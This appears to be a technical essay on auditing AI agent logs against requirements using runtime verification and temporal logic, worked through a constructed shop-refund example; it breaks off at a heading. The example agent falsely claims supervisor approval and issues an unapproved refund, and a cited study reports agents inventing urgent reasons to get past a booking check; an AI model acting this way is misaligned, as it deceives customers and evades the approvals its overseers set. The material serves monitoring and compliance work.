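# Auditing AI agent behaviour: from raw logs to verdicts on high-level requirements

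## The distance between an agent's log and the requirements on it

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until a task ends. Tools are functions that the surrounding software offers the model, for instance to look up an order, send an email or move money. Auditing an agent means examining a finished run and deciding whether the agent met the requirements that applied to it. The auditor's evidence is the log that the software wrote during the run. The requirements come from company policy, contracts or law, and people write them in ordinary language, in terms of refunds, approvals, consent and honest statements.

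Firms are held responsible for what their AI agents do. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the 2024 case in which Air Canada had to answer for false statements by its chatbot. Even ordinary steps can have legal consequences. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) gives two examples under European data protection law: an agent that looks up a customer by email address is processing personal data, and an agent that repeats a stored address in a reply is disclosing it and needs a lawful basis.

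### What a log contains

At each turn of the loop, the model receives the conversation so far and produces a message or a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The software executes the call and appends the result to the conversation. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes user and assistant messages. It treats these, together with tool calls and results, as the agent's observable behaviour and leaves out the model's internal reasoning. Each entry in such a log is a *record*, and the ordered sequence of records from one run is a *trace*.

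The following log is constructed and serves as the example throughout. It belongs to an imagined online shop whose agent handles complaints.

1. The customer writes that order 512 arrived broken.
2. The agent calls `get_order(512)`.
3. The tool returns the order, with a price of 140 euros.
4. The agent writes to the customer: "A supervisor has approved your refund."
5. The agent calls `http_post`, a general tool for sending data to a web address, with the address of the payments service and an amount of minus 140 euros.
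6. The call times out.
7. The agent makes the same call again.
8. The payments service returns OK.
9. The agent writes to the customer: "Your money is on its way."
10. The session closes.

The log contains no record of an approval. Three requirements apply to the agent:

- A: A refund above 100 euros needs a supervisor's prior approval of that refund.
- B: Before the refund, the agent tells the customer that payment takes up to ten days.
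- C: The agent confirms to the customer every refund it issues.

A list of the tool calls in this log would contain `get_order` once and `http_post` twice. It would not show whether the customer was refunded, who agreed to the refund, or what the customer knew at the time. More generally, Kekatos and colleagues observe that harm is seldom visible in any single call: a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it.

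The outcome of a run is no better guide. Elkoussy and Perez compare two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In one run the agent searched and read the files before answering, and in the other it gave the same answer without opening any files. An examiner who marks only the answer gives both runs the same grade, although the second agent had no evidence and would have been wrong if the code had differed from what the model had memorised.

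### Deciding the three requirements by hand

Requirement A applies only if a refund took place, and no record is labelled as a refund. The auditor has to know that sending a negative amount to the payments address returns money to a customer. Records 5 to 8 could represent one refund or two, because a timeout means only that no answer arrived in time, and the payments service may still have carried out the request. The example assumes that the service treats an identical repeated request as the same payment, so the four records amount to one refund of 140 euros. Without that assumption, the shop may have paid 280 euros. The call also has no order number, but the auditor can tie it to order 512 because the amount matches the price in record 3 and the session concerns no other order.

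The refund exceeds 100 euros, so it needed an approval. Record 4 mentions one, but it is a message from the agent to the customer, and an approval has to come from a supervisor. The auditor must therefore decide which sources can establish which facts. Kahani and colleagues make a similar decision for privacy rules. In their system, only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event, so a customer's message saying that he agreed to marketing yesterday does not create one. With record 4 set aside, nothing in the log approves the refund, and the agent broke A. This conclusion depends on the log being complete. If supervisors sometimes approved by telephone, a missing record would prove little, but in the example they approve only through a system that writes to this log.

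For requirement B, the auditor has to decide whether the refund happened at record 5, when the agent first sent the request, or at record 8, when the service accepted it. Either way, the agent's only earlier message is record 4, which contains nothing about how long payment takes, so the agent broke B and no later message could have fixed that. This was easy to judge because the agent never mentioned time. If it had written "this may take a week or so", the auditor would have had to decide whether those words amount to the notice that the shop requires.

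The agent met requirement C, since record 9 follows the refund and confirms it. Again, the auditor has to add a good deal to what the log records. The sentence "Your money is on its way" doesn't include the word "refund", the amount or the order number, so only a reader who knows what came before can take it as a confirmation. It would hardly confirm two payments, so the verdict also depends on the earlier decision to count one refund. It depends on record 10 too, because while the session was open the agent could still have issued another refund and left it unconfirmed.

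By the end, the auditor is working from a second, shorter sequence, made up of *events*. An event is something that happened, described at the level at which people write requirements. Deriving events from records is called *event abstraction*.

| Records | Event | What the auditor had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer reports damage to order 512 | A reading of the message |
| 2–3 | Agent looks up order 512, price 140 euros | Knowledge of the tool |
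| 4 | Agent claims that an approval exists | A reading of the message; a decision that the claim is no approval |
| 5–8 | Agent issues a refund of 140 euros for order 512 | Knowledge of the payments service; a decision about the timeout; a link to the order |
| 9 | Agent confirms the refund | A reading of the message in the light of records 1–8 |
| 10 | Session ends | Nothing |

Programs can also turn log records into events. Kekatos and colleagues worked with STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which an agent makes a chain of tool calls that look harmless one by one. One chain consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Their program drops the first two calls, which only read data, and turns the other two into an approval event followed by a destructive event. A rule that requires an approval before any destructive action therefore raises no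 alarm. Another chain yields a single export event with no approval anywhere in the log, so the rule raises an alarm. However, in the deletion example, the program identified the approval from the wording of one of the agent's own calls, and the two events don't establish that a person confirmed anything.

### Runtime verification, testing and proof

Computer scientists were checking single runs against stated requirements long before language models, in a field called *runtime verification*. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the discipline that develops techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The program that does the checking, called a *monitor*, reads a finite trace and returns a *verdict*.

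Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs a third verdict, inconclusive, because a monitor that can only answer yes or no has to call a requirement satisfied even when the next step may break it. They require the monitor to give a definite verdict as soon as no continuation of the run could overturn it, and not before. In the refund session, the verdict on A changes from inconclusive to violated at the refund and stays there, while the verdict on C remains inconclusive until the session closes. An auditor will also want the *witness*, the records or events that show why the monitor reached its verdict. For A, the witness is records 5 to 8 and the lack of any approval before them.

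Testing differs from monitoring in where the inputs come from. A tester of the shop's agent would invent a few hundred complaints and compare the agent's behaviour with what the tester expected. A monitor checks the sessions that customers started, which is why Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing. Because it uses only real sessions, monitoring needs no test cases but cannot reveal anything about situations that have not yet occurred.

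Proof aims to cover every possible execution of a system. Model checking automates this with a program that takes a mathematical model of the system and determines whether all of its executions satisfy the requirement. A requirement φ permits a certain set of traces. A model checker decides whether all of the system's traces belong to that set, while a monitor decides whether one observed trace does, which is often easier to compute. For agents, the larger obstacle to model checking is the lack of a reliable model. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a system a black box when no reliable model of it is available and an observer can only watch its executions, and runtime verification is applicable even to such systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, rates static verification of a whole pipeline that contains a large language model as currently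 impractical, and presents runtime verification as a complement to it.

The drawback is that a verdict on the session about order 512 covers only that session. Kahani and colleagues note that the same deployment can comply in one dialogue and fail in the next, with no change to code, prompt or model weights.

### Auditing and live monitoring

A monitor can run alongside the agent or process its log afterwards. Alamdari and colleagues use *monitoring* for continuous checking in real time and *auditing* for a systematic, possibly independent examination of past behaviour. They also show that the technical gap is small, because any monitor can serve as an auditor if one gives it the first record, then the first two, and so on, and collects the verdicts. For requirement A, if the refund is dated to the payments service's response, this procedure returns "undecided" for the first seven records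 and "violated" from record 8 onwards.

Live monitoring and auditing differ in what they can prevent and what they can know. A live monitor could have stopped the `http_post` in record 5, but before the timeout, the repetition and the answer existed, it would have had to judge whether the agent was about to issue a refund. An auditor has those later records and judges whether the agent issued the refund. Elkoussy and Perez apply the same rules both live and after the run. In live use, their software checks each proposed call against the run so far before executing it. A rule that something must eventually happen, such as requirement C, has to wait for the finished trace, because nobody can refute it while the run continues.

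An audit happens too late to stop the 140 euros from being paid. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) reports that offline monitoring puts little burden on the running system, since only the logging interferes with it, and recommends it mainly for double-checking systems that already inspire fairly high confidence. An agent with access to payments may not have earned that confidence, and where a mistake is hard to reverse, an audit works better alongside a live check than in place of one.

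Where a live check blocks calls, the auditor should ask for the log that includes them. Kahani and colleagues keep two traces for this purpose. The accepted trace contains what the monitor let through, and the audit trace contains every event the monitor observed, including those it blocked or redacted, each with its verdict. An auditor with only the accepted trace could not tell how often the agent attempted calls that were blocked.

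### Why free text is harder than program state

Monitors compute verdicts from *propositions*, basic statements that are true or false at a given step, such as "the start-up function has run" or "the traffic light is red". In the classical setting, the software provides these directly. Leucker and Schallhart describe a run as a sequence of actions or a sequence of states, where each state consists of the current values of the program's variables. The monitor checks a proposition by looking up a variable or matching the name of an action. Bollig allows for an observer who can see only some of the propositions. In his account, the propositions the observer sees are still correct, but the gaps may leave the verdict inconclusive.

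The refund log records the amount in a field, so a program can compare it with 100. No field records whether the customer knows about the ten days, so someone or something has to read the messages and decide. Alamdari and colleagues call any procedure that does this a *labelling function*. They write it as L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P, where *I* is the set of possible inputs to the agent, *O* is the set of its possible outputs and *P* is the set of propositions of interest. The function takes the inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of propositions that hold. It can be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, a language model or a person.

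The function takes the whole history because a single message may not be enough. "Your money is on its way" would confirm something different in a conversation about late wages. An agent can also announce a ten-day wait in hundreds of ways, including some that mention no number. Some propositions are also vague. One of the sample requirements in Alamdari and colleagues is that the agent warmly greet the customer before anything else, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a greeting is warm. Another forbids transactions above 10,000 dollars without human authorization, which can mostly be checked from the log's fields, provided that the log records authorizations.

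Messages can also be untrue. Record 5 shows the amount that the agent asked the payments service to move, but the approval in record 4 is only something that the agent wrote. The correct label for record 4 is therefore "agent claimed approval". A labelling function that marks it as "supervisor approved" has treated a claim as a fact, even though it parsed the sentence correctly.

Such mistakes carry over into the verdict. Alamdari and colleagues prove that no continuation of a run can overturn their monitor's definite verdicts, assuming a perfect labelling function, one that assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones. Given the wrong label for record 4, the same monitor finds no violation of A, and its output does not reveal the error. Kahani and colleagues identify the program that extracts data categories from text as their system's main failure mode. Kekatos and colleagues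 treat rules about the meaning of free text as outside the scope of structural checks on a trace.

### The sequence of tasks

To audit thousands of sessions in a way that others can repeat, the auditor divides the manual reading into tasks, each of which produces an input for the next.

1. Rule. The auditor rewrites the requirement as a *rule* that a program can decide on a trace of events, often in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. The rule for A refers to a refund, its amount, an approval, the person who gave it and the order that both concern. It thereby fixes the list of facts to look for.
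2. Log. The auditor establishes whether the log contains those facts and whether anyone could have forged or removed them. The product is a trace of records with known gaps. The gaps can end the audit: Kekatos and colleagues found that public collections of agent runs rarely record approvals and never record timestamps.
3. Events. A program groups the records into events and passes on a trace of events. Whatever it discards is lost to the later tasks. If it keeps "refund" and drops the amount, nobody can decide afterwards whether the 100-euro limit applied.
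4. Labels. The labelling function reads the messages and any other unstructured content, and attaches to each step the propositions that hold there.
5. Check. The monitor computes a verdict and a witness from the labelled trace. Some auditors instead give the whole log to a language model and ask it for the verdict, which merges this task with the previous two.
6. Test of the audit. The auditor runs the entire chain on sessions whose correct verdicts are already known and counts the missed violations and the false alarms. Each error goes back to the task that caused it, whether that was a badly written rule, a missing record, a wrong grouping or a wrong label.

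## Writing a requirement as a rule that can be checked

Under Requirement A, a supervisor must approve each refund above 100 euros before it is made. A person applying this requirement uses experience to fill in missing details, such as what counts as an approval and how long an approval stays valid. A program lacks that experience, so the writer of the rule has to settle these details in advance, and the shop, as the owner of the requirement, has to agree to them.

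### What the writer has to decide

The writer first defines each proposition in terms of the log. For A, the propositions are "the agent issues a refund" and "a supervisor approves it". The writer has to decide, for instance, whether the request in record 5 or the acceptance in record 8 counts as issuing the refund. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for an agent that books business trips. Its bans apply to any attempt to book, but only a confirmed booking fulfils the agent's duty to book. A shop could likewise forbid any attempt to pay out without approval. The formulas below use a simpler convention and count a refund as issued when the payments service accepts it.

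The writer also has to choose which objects the rule connects. The approval and the refund have to concern the same order, and presumably the same amount. The rule also has to specify whether the 100-euro threshold applies to each refund or to the total refunded for an order. As worded, A lets the agent pay out 140 euros as two 70-euro refunds without approval. The shop may not have intended this, but the writer has to ask the shop before correcting it.

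The word "prior" means that the approval must come before the action, but it doesn't limit the time between them. A rule without a time limit accepts an approval from last year as well as one from ten minutes ago. If approvals expire, the rule has to include how long they remain valid.

Finally, the writer must include any exceptions in the rule. If the shop waives approval for products under recall, a rule that doesn't mention recalls will produce a false alarm for every recalled order. The writer must also specify who can establish that an exception applies. In the travel manual that Anand and colleagues use, business class on a short flight requires an urgent reason. When the booking tool rejected a business-class request because it lacked an urgent reason, agents often made one up and tried again. The rule therefore accepts an urgent reason only if the user's original request contained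 it.

### Notation for order in time

The rules below use linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula combines propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and operators that refer to other steps of the trace. A trace satisfies a rule if its formula holds at the first step.

| Operator | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | There is a next step, and p holds there |
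| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| p W q | weak until | As p U q, except that q may never hold if p holds to the end |
| O p | once | p holds now or held at some earlier step |

Alamdari and colleagues write □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X. The textbook version of LTL describes runs that never end, but the readings above follow the version for finite traces that Anand and colleagues use, in which X p is false at the last step because no step follows it. Anything written with O can also be written with the other operators, but O makes prerequisites much easier to write.

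A first attempt at the three requirements looks like this:

- A: `G (refund_over_100 → O approval)`
- B: `G (refund → O notice)`
- C: `G (refund → F confirmation)`

The formula for B means that whenever the agent issues a refund, it has already given the customer the notice about the ten days. The ten days are part of what the message must contain, not a time limit on the agent, so they belong in the definition of `notice`. The same rule has a forward-looking form, `¬refund W notice`, which forbids refunds until the agent has given the notice. The formula for C uses F instead of O because the confirmation comes after the refund.

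Strictly, O also allows an approval at the same step as the refund. This makes no difference here, because an approval and a refund are separate events, each with its own step.

### Why requirement A needs variables

The formula for A above is *propositional*, so `approval` is only true or false at each step and does not specify what the supervisor approved. Suppose that in the same session a supervisor also approved a refund of 120 euros for order 498. From then on `O approval` is true, and the agent can refund order 512, or any other order, for any amount and any number of times without the monitor reporting a violation. The formula for C has a similar flaw, since a single confirmation at the end of the session would satisfy it for every earlier refund.

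Leaving out the objects can also cause false alarms. The travel manual forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 kilometres. Anand and colleagues point out that if the rule did not treat each route separately, one short route would forbid flights on all of them.

First-order temporal logic solves this by adding variables, together with ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). With *o* for an order, *a* for an amount and *s* for a person, the rules become:

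- A: `G ∀o ∀a (refund(o,a) ∧ a > 100 → O ∃s (approval(s,o,a) ∧ supervisor(s)))`
- B: `G ∀o ∀a (refund(o,a) → O notice)`
- C: `G ∀o ∀a (refund(o,a) → F confirmation(o,a))`

The formula for A now means that whenever the agent refunds more than 100 euros for an order, a supervisor has already approved that amount for that order. The notice in B has no variable, because the ten days are the same for every refund and one notice per session seems enough. A shop that wants a separate notice for each order would write `notice(o)`.

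The rule still has one gap. If the agent refunds 140 euros for order 512 twice, a single approval satisfies the rule both times, although A requires approval of each particular refund. The best remedy is to number each approval and include that number in the refund call, so that the rule can compare the two.

An existing tool for plain LTL can still handle many such rules. MENTOR keeps a separate copy of each formula for every order, route or other object that appears during the run. The definitions of the propositions must then compare each call's arguments with that object, because adding a variable to a proposition's name has no effect by itself. Anand and colleagues found that the automatic evaluator of SOP-Bench, a test collection of industrial procedures, accepts some incorrect runs because it does not read the arguments of tool calls, so they left it out of their main results.

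### Recurring templates

Many requirements about the order of events share a few basic forms. In the 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues catalogued such forms, known as property patterns, for people who verify software. Declare, a language that describes business processes by their constraints, has similar templates, each with a fixed translation into LTL. Three of these templates cover much of what a shop or bank requires of an agent.

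| Template | Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | `G ¬p` | p never happens | The agent never deletes an order |
| Precedence | `¬q W p` | q does not happen before p has happened | A and B |
| Response | `G (p → F q)` | Whenever p happens, q happens later | C |

Dwyer's patterns also have a scope, which limits a rule to part of the trace, such as the part after a certain event. The ban on short flights is an absence rule with such a scope. With *x* and *y* for the two cities, Anand and colleagues write it as `G (distance_small(x,y) → G ¬booked_flight(x,y))`, which forbids flights on a route once a check has shown the distance to be small. Declare also has stricter versions of its templates, such as alternate precedence, which requires a new p before each q. This would close the gap in A for a shop whose approvals have no numbers, because each refund of an order would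 need an approval more recent than the previous refund.

A template gives the writer a formula with a known meaning. The writer still has to supply the definitions of p and q, the variables and the exceptions.

### Four classes of requirement

Two rules with the same formula can differ greatly in how hard they are to check, depending on what the program has to examine.

| Class | Example | What the program needs |
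|---|---|---|
| Current call alone | No single refund exceeds 500 euros | The arguments of the call |
| Earlier data | A | Earlier events with their details, sometimes stored data |
| Elapsed time | The agent confirms each refund within an hour | Reliable times for both events |
| Meaning of text | B and C | A reading of the messages |

Rules about the current call are the easiest to check, but they alone can't enforce a requirement that depends on earlier calls. Progent, a guard for AI agents, applies rules to each call's arguments. Earlier calls can affect its decisions only through a language model that may rewrite the rules after each call. Anand and colleagues tested Progent on an office manual that lets an agent install software only after checking the software's tier and scanning it for vulnerabilities, so the same installation call is forbidden before those steps and permitted after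 them. Over all runs in that domain, Progent switched only once from blocking a call to allowing it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that depends on earlier data, set in a simulated shop from the benchmark τ-bench. Before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up a user, and that user must own the order. The program that checks the rule finds the lookup in the run's history, but it has to get the order's owner from the shop's database. This is simple while the agent is running. An auditor working months later needs the value from the time of the call, and the database may have changed since then.

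LTL can express the order of steps but not the time between them. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time intervals to the operators, so a one-hour limit on confirmations becomes `G ∀o ∀a (refund(o,a) → F[0,1h] confirmation(o,a))`. Some limits need arithmetic as well. For example, a sample requirement in Alamdari and colleagues says that an agent must not process transactions above an account's daily limit. If the limit applies to the day's total, the program has to add up the day's transactions and compare the sum with the limit.

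Where a requirement depends on the meaning of text, as B does, the formula may be a plain precedence rule and the propositions hard.

Many requirements fall into more than one class. C with a one-hour limit, for example, depends on the refund's details, the time and the meaning of a message. It helps to classify each proposition separately, because code can then decide those that depend only on fields in the log, and a reader is needed only for the rest. If the shop's approval system writes its decisions to the log, code can decide A without anyone reading messages.

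### Translation by a language model

A company handbook may contain hundreds of requirements, and few of the people who know them can write temporal logic. Language models can translate the requirements into formulas, but a grammatical formula can still be wrong. For example, `G (approval → F refund)` is valid LTL and contains the right propositions, but it mistranslates A because it requires the agent to pay every refund that a supervisor approves and permits refunds that no supervisor has approved.

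*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents. It reports, with moderate certainty, that leading models produce syntactically correct linear temporal logic (LTL) more than 90% of the time. The studies behind this finding concern translation into logic in general, and none of the three that the review describes as translating natural language into LTL involves an agent. The review describes LTL translation as poor in semantic correctness (whether the formula expresses what the requirement meant) but gives no percentage.

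The review's best-known figures on meaning come from a different task, a benchmark called Planetarium. Models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for stating the starting situation and the goal for a planning program. GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases and semantically correct in 24.8%, and the best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%. A PDDL problem contains no rule about the order of events, so these figures aren't error rates for requirements like A. Dantas and colleagues took the result from an earlier survey and rate its certainty as very low. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. The size of the gap between validity and correctness is still relevant, because it shows that checking whether a formula is well-formed establishes very little about its meaning.

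Published translations by specialists can also leave out parts of a policy. In the simulated shop of Kamath and colleagues, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula checks that the payment method either matches the one on the order or has "gift_card" in its name. It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool may. The same policy lets the agent identify a customer by email address or by name and postcode, but the rule they print for opening an order accepts only the lookup by email. An auditor who used that rule unchanged would report a violation for every customer the agent identified by name and postcode.

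*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes *mutual entailment* as the criterion for correctly translating a requirement into a formal rule. The requirement and the rule must allow the agent the same actions in every situation that the deployment can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the rule gives a definite answer in every situation but the requirement, written in ordinary language, is ambiguous in some. Someone has to interpret the requirement before comparing the two. If a language model does the interpreting, the comparison becomes probabilistic.

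The paper suggests three ways to weaken the criterion and treats each as an open research problem. The first is to agree on the vocabulary beforehand, for instance on who counts as a supervisor, since the comparison has no clear meaning without it. The second is to restrict the form of the rules or of the source text until the comparison becomes reliable, and templates such as precedence and response are a step towards this. The third is to use a translation method with a known limit on how far the rule can depart from the text.

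### From a manual to a set of rules

Anand and colleagues built MENTOR to translate a whole manual at once. A language model, the *translator*, receives the manual and a list of the agent's tools and writes two kinds of rules. LTL formulas specify the order of calls and the duties that the agent must complete. Argument constraints specify the permitted values. For example, a booking may specify business class only if the user gave an urgent reason and no economy seat was available. A solver, a program for logical and arithmetical conditions, can process these constraints, so the system can also propose a permitted value to the agent.

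A second model, the *evaluator*, reads the manual, writes test traces and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant. An ordinary program then applies the rules to these traces and reports every verdict that differs from the label. The translator can change the rule or contest the label by citing the manual, and the evaluator reviews any label that is contested. An *orchestrator* model settles any remaining disputes. The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a set number of rounds.

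The resulting rules work as a live check that blocks forbidden calls and suggests permitted ones. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in compliance with the manual in all five runs. With the check, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62% to 77% in an office domain of MANTRA, a collection of such tasks, and from 21% to 40% in a retail domain. Claude Haiku 4.5's gain in retail, from 23% to 26%, was within the margin of error. The small model Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% on banking tasks from another benchmark.

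These results measure the quality of the translation only indirectly. The rules were good enough to help, but an error in a rule affects the score only if it changes how a run ends. Part of the gain also comes from how the rules are enforced. With rules from the same translation loop, the small model Gemma 4 scored 62% in the office domain under AgentSpec, a rival guard, and 72% under MENTOR, compared with 51% with no guard. In further tests, compliance dropped when weaker models did the translating.

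Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between rules and test traces doesn't prove the rules correct. Claude Opus 5 did the work throughout the loop, so if it misread a sentence of the manual, the misreading could appear in both the rule and the labels, and the checking program would find no conflict. MENTOR's rules also cover only tool calls, so they could express A but not B or C, which concern what the agent tells the customer.

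### Testing a rule before using it

The auditor can test the rule on short traces with known answers, whether a person or a model wrote it. A person who did not write the rule should supply the answers, using only the requirement. The following traces would be a reasonable start for A. Every amount is 140 euros unless the table gives a different one.

| Trace | Correct verdict | Error that the trace would expose |
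|---|---|---|
| Approval for 512, refund for 512 | Satisfied | Rule too strict |
| Refund for 512, approval for 512 | Violated | Order of events ignored |
| Approval for 498, refund for 512 | Violated | Missing variable |
| Agent claims an approval, refund for 512 | Violated | Claim treated as approval |
| Refund of exactly 100 euros, no approval | Satisfied | "At least 100" instead of "above 100" |
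| Approval for 512, two separate refunds for 512 | Violated | One approval used twice |

The first-order formula for A misses the violation in the last trace. The propositional formula misses it too, and also gives the wrong answer on the third trace. A rule writer who has to produce such traces will usually notice these gaps before the rule is used on customers' sessions.

A rule can also pass because nothing triggered it. Any formula of the form `G (refund → …)` is true of a trace without refunds, which specialists call *vacuous* satisfaction. This is correct for a session about a lost password. But suppose the definition of a refund looks for a tool named `issue_refund`, while the agent pays through `http_post`. The audit would then report perfect compliance, whatever refunds the agent made. To find such rules, the auditor counts the archived sessions that trigger each rule. If A is never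 triggered in a year of sessions, although the payments service lists thousands of refunds above 100 euros, the definition is wrong. The auditor also counts how often each exception applies, because a rule whose exception always applies can never be violated.

The owner of the requirement then has to review the rule, which is hard to do from a page of formulas. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that people often find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the general principle behind their judgement. The auditor should therefore show the owner the test traces with their verdicts, especially the borderline ones, such as the two refunds of 70 euros. MENTOR stores each rule with the manual sentence it came from, so a reviewer can compare the two without searching. If the owner disagrees with a verdict, either the rule or the requirement has to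 change.

### The objection that formalising loses the meaning

Some critics doubt that a formula can fully represent a social requirement, however much it is tested. Alamdari and colleagues, who advocate temporal logic for audits, warn of what earlier writers called the *formalism trap*, in which a formal representation fails to capture the full complexity of a social concept. They add that the choice of what to encode reflects whose interests the writer puts first. Requirements A, B and C in the example illustrate this because they apply only once a refund has taken place. An agent that refused every refund, including those the shop owes by law, would satisfy all three in every session, and the results would not show that the customer with the broken order had been refused.

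Krentsel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from software engineering. Part of what people want is tacit, and they discover it only when something goes wrong. In one of their examples, a company doesn't realise that it needs human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. They describe four ways in which a written requirement departs from the intention behind it: it may omit something, be ambiguous, conflict with another requirement, or fall out of date. They argue that in an open and changing environment, nobody can in general certify that a written requirement matches the intention.

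Defenders of explicit rules can accept all of this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that people can explain a decision by citing the rule behind it, and can analyse a rule independently of the cases it has been applied to so far. Alamdari and colleagues cite a similar demand in the auditing literature for explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague judgements that a system is "fair" or "safe". A customer or regulator can object that 100 euros is too high a threshold, or that a supervisor who approves fifty refunds a minute isn't meaningfully reviewing them, but would find it much harder to dispute an examiner's overall impression.

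The reply works for what the rule contains, provided that the people affected can read the rule. Anand and colleagues note that even experts find it difficult to formalise requirements, and customers will probably find the formulas no easier to read. So the shop should publish the rule as a plain sentence with a set of example cases, along with the formula. The reply is weaker against omissions, because someone who reads only the existing rules can't see which ones are missing. To find missing rules, the auditor has to follow up complaints and read some complete sessions together with the owner, asking whether anything in them was unacceptable. Krentsel and colleagues recommend this kind of loop for software, in which people use evidence from actual operation to revise the requirements.

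## Making sure the log contains the facts the rule needs

A monitor can use only recorded facts to decide whether a rule was followed. Developers mostly write logs to find faults in their software, so an auditor with a rule to check often finds that the log lacks an order number, an approval or a time. Developers can prevent this by starting from the rules and working out what the software should record.

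### Designing the log around the requirements

*An Entry Point for Formal Methods* (Barringer, Groce and colleagues, 2010) recommends writing each requirement as a statement about a sequence of events, and making the software log those events. It also recommends checking formal specifications against the logs a system already produces. The paper proposed this for the flight software of NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. Even a short test of that software produced hundreds of thousands of events, too many to read. The test engineers had been checking them with hand-written Python scripts, which were hard to understand and often failed when the timing of events changed.

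They define a log as a sequence of events and an event as a mapping from names to values, such as kind = refund, order = 512, amount = 140. They distinguish five kinds of event, which they claim suit any monitored system. The right-hand column below applies them to the shop.

| Kind of event | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Command given to the system | The customer complains about order 512 |
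| Product that the system delivers | The agent's message to the customer |
| Regular sample of the system's state | The balance of the refund account every hour |
| Change of state | Order 512 changes from "paid" to "refunded" |
| Step that the system performs | The agent calls `http_post` |

The refund log contains commands, products and steps, but no samples or changes of state. It records what the agent sent to the payments service and what came back, so the auditor has to infer from this that the order is now refunded.

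One of their sample rules shows why events also need identifiers. It requires that, after every command with name *x* and number *y*, the log contain a dispatch and exactly one success with the same name and number, in either order, and no failure. The number lets the engineers match each success to its command even if they sent the same command many times. The two `http_post` calls in the refund log have no such number, so the auditor needed an outside assumption to count them as one refund.

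The paper is a short account of work in progress. Engineers adopted the tool for testing two software modules, but Barringer and colleagues did not measure whether it found more faults than the scripts had. They also do not settle whether a good programming library would have worked as well as a formal language. Their advice about logs applies either way, because a script needs the same facts as a formula.

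### When a log is sufficient for a rule

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an exact condition for what a log must preserve. The paper presents AgenticRV, software that connects different types of monitor to the same agent. Each monitor receives a *view* of the run that contains only selected fields. A view is sufficient for a rule if any two runs that look the same in it must get the same verdict under that rule.

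Formally, let *H* be the set of runs that can occur in the deployment, finished or still in progress. For a run τ, let obs(τ) be the view of it and b(τ) the correct answer for the rule. The view is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in *H*:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)

Ferrando proves that runs with the same view always have the same correct answer exactly when some function computes the correct answer from the view alone. If such a function exists, it returns the same answer for equal views. Conversely, if runs with the same view always have the same correct answer, the function can return the answer for any run with the given view.

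Suppose the shop's log leaves out order numbers. In one session, a supervisor approves a refund of 140 euros for order 512, and the agent refunds 140 euros for order 512. In another, the supervisor approves 140 euros for order 498, but the agent refunds 140 euros for order 512. Both logs read "approval of 140 euros, refund of 140 euros". The first session satisfies requirement A, but the second violates it, so no monitor, language model or person can judge both correctly from this log.

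The ten-record session from the beginning would still receive the correct verdict, because it contains no approval for any order. A log can therefore contain enough information to judge the sessions an auditor happens to look at, but still lack facts needed to apply the rule to other sessions.

The condition also depends on what can happen in the deployment. If the shop's software opens a new session for every order and stores each approval in the session it belongs to, the second of these sessions can't occur, and the log doesn't need order numbers. The auditor should record such assumptions, since a software update can make them false.

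An auditor whose log lacks facts the rule needs can treat every ambiguous session as a violation. This catches every violation but also flags some sessions that complied, and as Ferrando notes, the auditor still can't distinguish the violations from the compliant sessions.

The auditor can run a simple check by passing the test traces from the rule-writing stage through the same logging and filtering as real sessions and comparing the results. If two traces with different correct verdicts come out identical, the log lacks a fact the rule needs. Passing this check proves little about other runs, so someone still has to review the choice of fields for each rule. AgenticRV checks that a monitor's configuration has the right structure, but not whether the monitor receives enough information to apply its rule.

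A sufficient log can be much smaller than a complete one. If a trusted component has verified the supervisor's identity and tied the approval to the right order, the monitor needs only the result, not the supervisor's login details. However, discarding records that seem irrelevant can change a verdict. In one of Ferrando's examples, an agent is allowed to repair a system only if someone approved the repair within the last six recorded steps. If the log omits the diagnostic steps in between, an approval from eight steps ago may appear to be four steps old.

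### Attempts and completed effects

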